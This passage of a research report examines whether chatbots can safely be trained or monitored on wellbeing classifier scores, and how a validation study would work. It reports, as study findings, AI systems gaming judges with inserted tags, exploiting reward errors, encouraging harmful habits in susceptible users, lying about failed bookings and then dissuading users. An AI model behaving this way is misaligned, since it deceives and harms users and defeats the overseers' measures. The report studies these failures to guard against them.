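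This guarantee is of little use when the correlation is weak. The largest score gain possible at a given drift is √χ², and at r = 0.14 the formula guarantees a benefit only if training achieves at least 99% of that maximum, compared with 44% at r = 0.9. The training that mostly added reassurance has a χ² of about 8,900, so the formula subtracts 93 from a score gain of 2.58. Because the formula gives only a lower limit, a negative result means that the correlation and the drift are not enough to rule out harm, not that users will suffer.

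Limits on drift can still work well. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot on scores from a small reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, and used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Without a limit, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. It rose instead to 16.81 with a KL penalty and to 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The penalty results are for the best strength they tried, which they needed the true reward to find. A company training on a wellbeing score would need outcome data to choose the strength this way.

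Limits on single responses may also fail over a long conversation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a system trained partly to save money gave slightly less insulin than normal at each step, and over time the patients' blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a chatbot could encourage a little more reliance in every reply, staying within the limit each time, and have a very different relationship with the user after 50 messages. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend limiting drift in the situations a system reaches as well as in its actions. The two limits are equivalent for chatbots trained on one reply at a time, but the researchers expect this to change as developers train on whole conversations.

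### Rare but enormous errors

KL limits can fail completely if the score has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but still likely enough for training to exploit within the limit. Suppose one response in a million has an error of +1,000, on a scale where scores typically vary by about 1. If training makes such responses one in a hundred, the average score rises by about 10, but the KL is only about 0.08. The other 99% of responses benefit users no more than before.

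Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score within any KL limit while giving users almost no more benefit than the starting model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that limiting a stricter measure of drift, the Rényi divergence, prevents unlimited growth in the score under certain conditions, but this doesn't ensure that users benefit.

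Wellbeing classifiers mostly avoid this danger because they output either a yes/no label or a probability between 0 and 1. Converting the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, would remove that protection.

Kwa and colleagues also report a more encouraging result: if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true benefit, and benefit has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the average benefit grow without limit. But a wellbeing score's errors are unlikely to be independent of the benefit. In the two-feature example, reassurance raises the score and lowers the benefit, so responses with large positive errors also tend to be bad for users. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models that seemed to be light-tailed, and they suspect that this kind of dependence is why training on reward models still goes wrong.

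### When more training makes things worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known measurements of this problem in 2022. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judgment and optimized other models against an imperfect imitation of that reward model. The true reward rose at first, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL, then declined as optimization continued, a pattern researchers call overoptimization. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

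*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimization a given amount of data can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of pairs of responses. Smaller models learned from these comparisons, then chose the best of up to 8,192 new responses to each prompt. The highest true reward they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain in reward were exactly proportional to that quantity, using 300,000 comparisons instead of 600 would increase the gain by only about 40%.

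Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A company with long-term outcomes for only a few hundred users should therefore set a low limit when training on that data.

The same pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. But random errors average out as data accumulate, whereas a classifier's consistent bias toward reassurance does not. A reward model trained on 300,000 comparisons from such a classifier would very reliably score reassuring responses higher.

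Language models that act as judges can also give high scores to text that no sensible person would accept. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small model judged answers to math problems on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a limit on training, the judge's scores rose sharply, but the share of correct answers peaked early. The trained model learned to add brackets and HTML tags that raised its scores. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this.

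A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses may be a poor predictor of whether training will exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) taught small math models some tricks, then trained them against several judges. The judges' ordinary accuracy did not predict exploitation. In every main run in which a model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the trick with the greatest exposure, which is how often the model uses a trick multiplied by how often it fools the judge.

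A wellbeing classifier might have the same problem. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's responses contain the phrase "I'm always here for you", and the phrase wrongly earns a good score 20% of the time. Another phrase wrongly earns a good score 90% of the time but appears in only 0.1% of responses. The first phrase is wrongly rewarded in 1% of all responses and the second in only 0.09%, so training would probably exploit the first one sooner. An audit of the classifier's error rates alone would flag the second phrase instead, and checking the classifier's agreement with human raters on old conversations would reveal neither.

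### Harm to a small group

Training can also help most users and harm a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed this in an early experiment with simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users brought personal problems to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and some gave a thumbs up when it encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice.

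The chatbot recognized the susceptible users from their background descriptions, many of which implied that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no change in the chatbot when 2% of the users it was trained with were susceptible. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data in some runs, improved the test results but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

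Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how common the problem would be among real people. It also used the simulated users' ratings rather than a classifier's scores. A company would probably use one classifier for everyone, so the chatbot couldn't tailor its replies to each rater's weaknesses. But the classifier could still misjudge some users more often than others, such as those who joke about their distress.

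An average correlation can hide such a group. Suppose that score and benefit correlate at +0.15 across responses for 98% of users and at −0.5 for the other 2%. The average correlation is then +0.14. If training raises everyone's score by two standard deviations and these relationships hold, the 98% gain 0.3 standard deviations of benefit, the 2% lose 1, and the average user gains 0.27. A company that measured the average outcome correctly would see a success, unlike in the surrogate paradox, where the average user ends up worse off. Yet among a million users, 20,000 would be doing much worse. A trial of 1,000 people would include only about 20 people from this group, and the researchers might not know who they were.

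The correlation for the small group does not have to be negative before training. A chatbot that treats everyone alike may show no sign of a problem until it learns to behave differently with people who seem dependent on it.

Later experiments tested a related concern, that what pleases people immediately may not help them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) trained two shopping assistants on feedback from a language model playing the customer. One assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, the other from ratings given after the simulated customer found out whether the product met their needs. In a study with 200 people, the assistants' initial ratings were similar, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once people learned what they had bought, the rating of the assistant trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate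 was 64% for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 23% for the other.

In a month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, chatbots that sought a relationship with users improved their mood in the moment more than chatbots that avoided one. The effect faded over repeated sessions, and participants' longer-term wellbeing did not improve. A developer who used momentary mood as the reward would still have chosen the relationship-seeking chatbot.

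### Should developers train on wellbeing scores?

The best argument for using a wellbeing score as a reward is that the alternatives may be worse. Developers already train chatbots on which responses people prefer, and companies have commercial reasons to increase engagement. Suppose that, across responses, long-term benefit has a correlation of −0.05 with approval and +0.1 with a wellbeing score. Picking the top-scoring of 16 responses by wellbeing instead of approval would then turn a loss of 0.09 standard deviations in long-term benefit into a gain of 0.18. Anderson and colleagues come closest to this position, arguing that training on immediate approval teaches chatbots to validate whatever users say. They point out that OpenAI has had to withdraw overly flattering updates.

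However, nobody has measured either correlation. A wellbeing classifier may also give high scores to the same warm phrases that users approve of, in which case adding the score to the reward would increase the pressure toward reassurance. To prevent this, Anderson and colleagues propose training on several separate goals, including truthfulness and users' control over their own decisions, so that warmth alone can't produce a high reward. They would also make the resulting chatbot an optional mode, which addresses the objection that it might lecture people who never asked for it. The case against using approval as reward is strong, but it doesn't show that an untested wellbeing score would do better. Anderson and colleagues themselves would validate a score before training on it.

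A more cautious option is to use scores only to penalize clear harms. Anderson and colleagues include this in their proposal, which would have training set explicit bounds on manipulation, unjustified agreement and encouraging a user to escalate. As with flattery, a developer can object to these faults without outcome data. A penalty also stops mattering once the chatbot avoids the fault, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for adding more and more reassurance.

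OpenAI's test for emotional reliance has this form, although OpenAI presents it as an evaluation. A grading model checks only whether a response violates OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. OpenAI's October 2025 model already scored 0.976, so training on this test could have raised the score by at most 0.024.

The main objection is that a chatbot may replace an obvious fault with a subtle one. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a ticket-booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The researchers also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do, which is closer to a penalty, and no version was clearly best. A chatbot penalized for encouraging dependence might similarly stop saying "I'll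 miss you" and start ending every reply with a question that keeps the user talking.

Supporters of penalties can reply that filtering often reduced harmful behavior in these experiments, and that removing a clear fault is worthwhile even if others remain. This argument seems right for faults that are wrong in themselves, such as claiming to have feelings in order to stop someone from leaving. It is weaker for vaguer signs, such as warmth or talk about loneliness, because a chatbot that avoids them could be less useful to people who need support.

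Other developers might use the score only to monitor the chatbot, not to train it. The chatbot then has no chance to learn the classifier's weaknesses, so a change in the score is more likely to reflect a real change in conversations. OpenAI has described adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, though this doesn't commit the company to keeping the test out of training.

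Monitoring can turn into optimization without anyone intending it. If a company builds 16 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best wellbeing score, it has done best-of-16 sampling on whole models. This is much weaker optimization than training, because choosing among 16 options has a KL of at most about 1.8, compared with 4.5 for the training in the two-feature example, and none of the 16 versions was trained to raise the score. Training against one classifier and monitoring with another helps only if the two make different mistakes.

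Critics can also object that monitoring helps nobody unless the company acts on it. The company can act without retraining the model, for instance by reminding people to take breaks during long sessions, as ChatGPT does. Anderson and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They argue that if a model has learned to seek approval, features added around it will constantly work against its training. Still, the present evidence supports monitoring better than any other use of the scores, because a mistaken score would mislead the company without also training the chatbot to exploit it.

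The remaining option is to train on what users report days or weeks later, which Anderson and colleagues favor once researchers have validated the reports. The shopping experiment gives the best reason to try it. People who know how a decision turned out are less likely to rate empty promises highly, so training on their judgments reinforces such promises less.

Later reports are expensive and raise privacy concerns. They also provide little information about which responses mattered, because a user who has 30 conversations in a month, with 20 replies in each, receives 600 replies and might fill in one questionnaire. People who feel worse may not answer it, and someone who has become dependent on the chatbot may report being delighted with it. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimize for signals such as engagement, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits.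 They would collect as little data as possible and only from people who agree.

Liang and colleagues avoided waiting for outcomes by having a language model simulate them. This works when the model can check a product's features, but no one has shown that a model can simulate how lonely a person will be in six months. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model on real reports to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early messages, which would let developers give rewards along the way. Such a model would itself produce a wellbeing score, and a chatbot could learn to exploit that score's errors too.

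## What an adequate validation study would need

To test whether a wellbeing score predicts how users fare later, a company could score their conversations for a month, wait, and then measure how they are doing. The OpenAI and MIT trial gathered most of the data for a four-week version of this test. A purpose-built study would need more people, a longer follow-up and a plan for handling participants who drop out. If the company also wants to use the score to judge new models, it would have to assign models to users at random.

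### The regression to run

The main analysis predicts each user's later outcome from their earlier score, along with simpler facts that might predict it just as well:

later loneliness = a + b × score + c × starting loneliness + d × minutes of use + e × prior traits + error

Users fill in the first loneliness questionnaire before the month whose conversations are scored. The company records their minutes of use during that month, and they fill in the final questionnaire at least six months later. Prior traits include age, whether the person lives alone, and how long they have had an account.

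The traits should also include why people use the chatbot, because a few survey questions about motives may predict long-term outcomes without the classifier. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults about their motives and measured their problematic use a year later. People with stronger motives of any kind, even practical ones, tended to report more problematic use. The extent of their AI use for managing feelings explained more of this link than their frequency of use did. But Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so some of the problems may have existed at the start.

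The coefficient b shows whether the score adds information. To measure how much the score improves the forecast, researchers should test the forecast on users whose data they did not use to fit the formula, because adding even worthless predictors always improves the fit to the original data. In a sample of 981 people, 25 useless classifiers would seem to explain about 2.5% of the variance that the other predictors left unexplained, which is more than active days explained among users of Ash. Researchers can fit the formula with and without the score on 80% of users, compare the errors on the other 20%, and repeat until they have held out every user once.

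Error in the first questionnaire can also produce a false coefficient. In the earlier example, a classifier that detected only current loneliness had a coefficient of about 0.045. Averaging two questionnaires taken a week apart at the start would cut this to about 0.024, if their errors were unrelated.

Researchers should choose one main score and one main outcome in advance, since testing 25 classifiers against four outcomes would produce about five significant results by chance. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that a study should specify what would count as an adverse change, and why.

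### Following the same users repeatedly

With several rounds of scores and questionnaires, researchers can separate differences between people from changes within a person. They split each monthly activation rate into the user's own average and that month's departure from it:

next month's loneliness = a + B × user's average rate + W × (this month's rate − user's average rate) + error

The table returns to Ana and Ben, with invented figures for three months.

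| User | Activation rate | Departure from own average | Loneliness the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | −5 | 1.6 |
| Ana | 10% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ana | 15% | +5 | 1.4 |
| Ben | 35% | −5 | 3.1 |
| Ben | 40% | 0 | 3.0 |
| Ben | 45% | +5 | 2.9 |

Here B is +0.05 per percentage point, because Ben has the higher average rate and is lonelier. W is −0.02, because Ana and Ben are each less lonely after a month with more flagged conversations. An analyst who fitted one line to all six rows would get +0.045 and might wrongly treat a rise in Ana's rate as a warning.

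Each questionnaire should also ask about recent events that could affect both the score and the outcome. In Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less socially connected four months later, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*.

### How many users, and which ones

The number of users needed depends on r, the correlation between score and outcome that remains after adjusting for the other predictors. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level,

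n = (2.80 / arctanh r)² + 3.

| Remaining correlation | Share of leftover variance explained | Users who must finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 194 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 783 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | about 3,140 |
| 0.02 | 0.04% | about 19,600 |

A correlation of 0.10 is small. If starting loneliness and the other facts explain 75% of the variance in later loneliness, adding the score would raise that to only 75.25%. A company that finds no correlation in a study of 783 people can therefore conclude that the score is of little use for forecasting loneliness across its users as a whole. To test 25 classifiers separately, with a stricter significance threshold (0.2% instead of 5%) to guard against chance findings, it would need about 1,540 people to detect the same correlation.

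These numbers hold only if the relationship between classifier scores and long-term outcomes is about the same for everyone. If harm is concentrated among the heaviest 1% of users, a random sample of 1,000 people would include about 10 of them. Detecting even a strong correlation of 0.3 within that group takes 85 people, so a random sample would need to include about 8,500. Recruiting 500 people from the heaviest 1% and 500 from everyone else would be far cheaper.

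Fang and colleagues report that the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

If the study oversamples heavy users, researchers should weight each group by its share of all users when they estimate averages. Suppose the heaviest 1% of users make up half the sample, and 30% of them become dependent, compared with 5% of the others. The rate in the sample is 17.5%, but the rate among all users is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.25%. Researchers should also recruit long-standing users, since the two-week break from AI had a larger effect on their loneliness.

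### What a flag means for one user

Even a classifier that passes these tests may be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 500 of 100,000 users (0.5%) will become seriously dependent on the chatbot, a classifier with 80% sensitivity flags 400 of them. With 98% specificity, it also flags 2% of the other 99,500 users, or 1,990 people. Only 400 of the 2,390 flags, about one in six, are correct.

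A real classifier might do much worse. If it had the error rates of the depression model that Sehgal and colleagues tested, only about one in 130 flags would be correct at the same prevalence of 0.5%.

A company's response to a flag should reasonably depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Asking an optional question about how the user is doing does little harm to the five wrongly flagged people, but limiting their access or telling a relative could harm them a lot. Sehgal and colleagues suggest light measures such as optional summaries of recurring themes.

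A questionnaire could serve as a second check. If it correctly identifies 80% of the real cases and 90% of the false alarms, and its errors are unrelated to the classifier's, 320 real cases and 199 false alarms remain. About 62% of the remaining flags are correct, but the company has missed 180 of the 500 people it was looking for, even if everyone responds.

The same classifier can still be used to estimate how common the problem is, since correcting for its error rates recovers the true 0.5% from the 2.39% of users it flags. But a small error in the assumed specificity can make this estimate badly wrong. If the specificity is 97.5% and the analyst assumes 98%, the estimate is 1.1%, more than twice the true figure. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 2% to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 75,000 users who don't have the problem.

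Changes over time are easier to estimate, because a constant false-alarm rate mostly cancels out. If the flagged share rises from 2.39% to 2.78%, the true share has risen by 0.39 / 0.78 = 0.5 percentage points. The estimate would be almost the same if specificity were 97.5%.

### Users who drop out

Of the 2,539 people recruited for the OpenAI and MIT trial, 981 finished (39%). *Living with AI Companions* retained 439 of 1,182 participants (37%) over about a year. At these rates, a study that needs 3,140 people to finish would have to recruit more than 8,000.

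If the worst-off users drop out, a larger sample will not correct the resulting bias. In a hypothetical study, 150 of 500 users with high scores become very lonely, as do 50 of 500 with low scores, so the true rates are 30% and 10%. If 80% of the other users answer the last questionnaire but only 30% of the very lonely ones do, the rates among respondents are 13.8% and 4.0%, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 10. If only 10% of the very lonely high scorers answer, perhaps because they have quit the chatbot in distress, the observed rate among high scorers falls to 5.1%, close to the low scorers' 4.0%, and the score looks almost worthless.

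Researchers can't assume that the bias is always in this direction. In *Living with AI Companions*, people with lower wellbeing were more likely to return. The study also kept following people who gave up chatbots, 108 of the 439 participants. A company that surveys people only inside its app would lose everyone who stops using it.

Better retention is possible, at least over shorter periods. Kirk and colleagues kept 1,820 of 2,028 people for four weeks of almost daily tasks. They paid an hourly wage plus a bonus for each completed week, and let participants miss one session a week. A longer study should collect contact details that don't depend on the app or a recruitment website. Researchers could also pick 100 dropouts at random and pay them much more to answer one last questionnaire. Comparing their loneliness with that of the people who stayed would let the researchers estimate how much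 dropout has distorted the result.

### A trial of different chatbot versions

The strongest feasible design would randomly assign consenting users to versions of a chatbot that differ in the behavior being scored, then follow them for 6 to 12 months. Researchers would run the regression within each version and check whether the versions that lowered the score also improved the outcome. A single trial would give only a few such comparisons, so validating the score as a surrogate would take many more experiments.

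Kirk and colleagues have shown how to build the versions. They used a steering vector to make five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the versions. The trait rose steadily with the strength of the vector, and the text stayed coherent.

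Changing a chatbot's warmth without changing its other behavior is difficult. In automated tests over a slightly wider range of settings, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. If users of a warmer chatbot fared worse, sycophancy rather than warmth could be the reason. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, so a trial that compared only the two extremes could miss the most harmful version.

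To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness between two versions, a study would need about 800 people per version to finish it. This assumes that starting and final loneliness correlate at 0.7. Detecting half that difference would take about 3,200 people per version.

A validation study needs a long follow-up because feelings may change before behavior does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), but their time spent with others did not differ significantly. A trial of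 6 to 12 months could show whether the dissatisfaction fades or people start seeing less of their friends.

The study should measure some outcomes without relying on users' self-reports. With users' permission, researchers could ask a friend or partner about them, or count their phone calls. Kirk and colleagues measured behavior by letting participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Those participants reported more sadness about the conversations ending than those who didn't (65.6 versus 35.9 out of 100). But many users of the coldest version also said goodbye, and they were more likely to feel worse afterwards, so observed behavior also needs careful interpretation.

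A group that goes without AI would show whether any version is better than none, but it would be expensive. If participants were paid $40 a week, as they were in the two-week experiment, six months would cost $1,040 per person.

### Consent, privacy and access to the logs

Researchers should not assign people to a version they believe is harmful. They can compare versions that a company already considers fit for release, or test the current version against one designed to be safer. The second option protects participants better, but the versions may differ too little to have measurably different effects on loneliness.

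Some risk remains even with ordinary versions. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one, an additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If that held in the proposed trial, about 35 more people in a group of 800 would show this pattern. Participants should know about this risk before they agree to take part, even though the pattern isn't a clinical diagnosis.

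In that study, participants could press a "Report Harm" button to end a conversation and alert the researchers, but they used it only for technical problems. Someone who is slowly becoming dependent may see nothing to report. An independent board should therefore compare the groups after each questionnaire and be able to stop a version. Users in danger should get help whichever version they have, and the researchers should record that help because it may change the outcome.

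Privacy is easier to protect if no researcher reads the conversations. Phang and colleagues describe how, for its survey of ordinary users, OpenAI ran the classifiers automatically, stored only the labels and linked them to survey answers through internal user identifiers. In a new study, the company could send the labels to a university under a random code, and the university could keep the questionnaires. The labels would still be sensitive, because anyone who broke the code might learn that a named customer had been labelled lonely or dependent. Deleting the conversations would make it impossible to rescore them with a better classifier, so users could decide separately whether to let the company keep them for that purpose.

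People seem more willing to share records of their use than the text of their chats. In the two-week experiment, 326 of the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey (74%) gave Zhao and colleagues their ChatGPT usage data. Only about one in five Character.AI users in the earlier survey donated conversations. The samples and payments differed, so the comparison is rough.

Only the company can randomly assign its ordinary users to versions of its product and score all their conversations, although outside researchers can recruit people to donate conversations or build their own chatbots. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, so it would be reasonable for it to supply the versions and labels while an independent team registers the analysis, collects the outcomes and has a guaranteed right to publish. Tech Policy Press' *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms* argues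 that funding should be independent too, with AI companies committing 3–5% of their annual research budgets to it. It also proposes that clinics ask new patients about AI use and enroll them in long-term studies, which would reach people who have already stopped using a chatbot.

### Why a validation expires

A validation result applies to one judge model, one chatbot and one population of users. If the company replaces the judge model that assigns the labels, a small increase in false alarms could look like a rise in dependence. To check for this, the company can have the old and new judge models score the same stored conversations.

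Changes to the chatbot are harder to deal with. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. By the end of a 12-month trial, most people may be using a noticeably warmer chatbot than the one in the study. Users change as well. Of the 331 people in *Living with AI Companions* who still used chatbots after a year, 173 described the relationship as companionship at the start and 217 at the end.

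If the company trains a new version on the score, it needs a new test even if nothing else changes, because the training can lower users' scores without making them less lonely. Repeating the regression among users of the new version might not reveal this, so the company has to randomly assign users to the old and new versions and compare their outcomes.

Anderson and colleagues recommend rerunning the same test scenarios after each model update to see whether the chatbot disagrees more or less often. This is quick and worth doing, but it measures only the chatbot. To measure users as well, a company could keep a standing panel of several thousand people who answer a questionnaire every three months. At each release, a random half of the panel would get the new version three months late. Comparing the two halves would detect early harm, but not effects that take a year to appear.

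### Studies under way

Several recent studies include parts of this design, but none reports a test of whether each user's transcript score predicts a later outcome.

| Study | What researchers assigned at random | Starting outcome measured | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Five levels of relationship-seeking | Yes | 4 weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three chatbot styles or no chatbot | Yes | 3 weeks |
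| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Yes | About 4 weeks |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Nothing | Yes | About 12 months |
| Suh and colleagues | Nothing for the follow-up year | No | About 12 months |

A search for registered and funded studies up to early December 2026 found none that randomly assigns chatbot versions, scores transcripts and follows users for at least six months. The AEA RCT Registry entry *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly* describes a trial led from Peking University that would randomly assign villages to an AI companion or to life as usual, then measure loneliness and life satisfaction. The trial was planned for December 2025 to June 2026, and the registry listed it as still in development. It could show whether having a companion helps, but it would not compare different versions of the companion.

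OpenAI has also offered money for outside research. Its call for proposals on AI and mental health closed in December 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A larger program offers $5 million for studies of people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project (OpenAI, *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026). OpenAI planned to notify the winners by November 13, 2026, and expects interim updates in early 2027. One of the funded projects might test conversation scores.

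The funding call encourages researchers to publish but does not require it, and it does not mention access to ChatGPT's logs. Paying 3,000 people $10 for each of six questionnaires would cost $180,000, well within the largest grant. For most research teams, getting the logs and permission to vary the chatbot's behavior is probably a bigger obstacle than paying participants.
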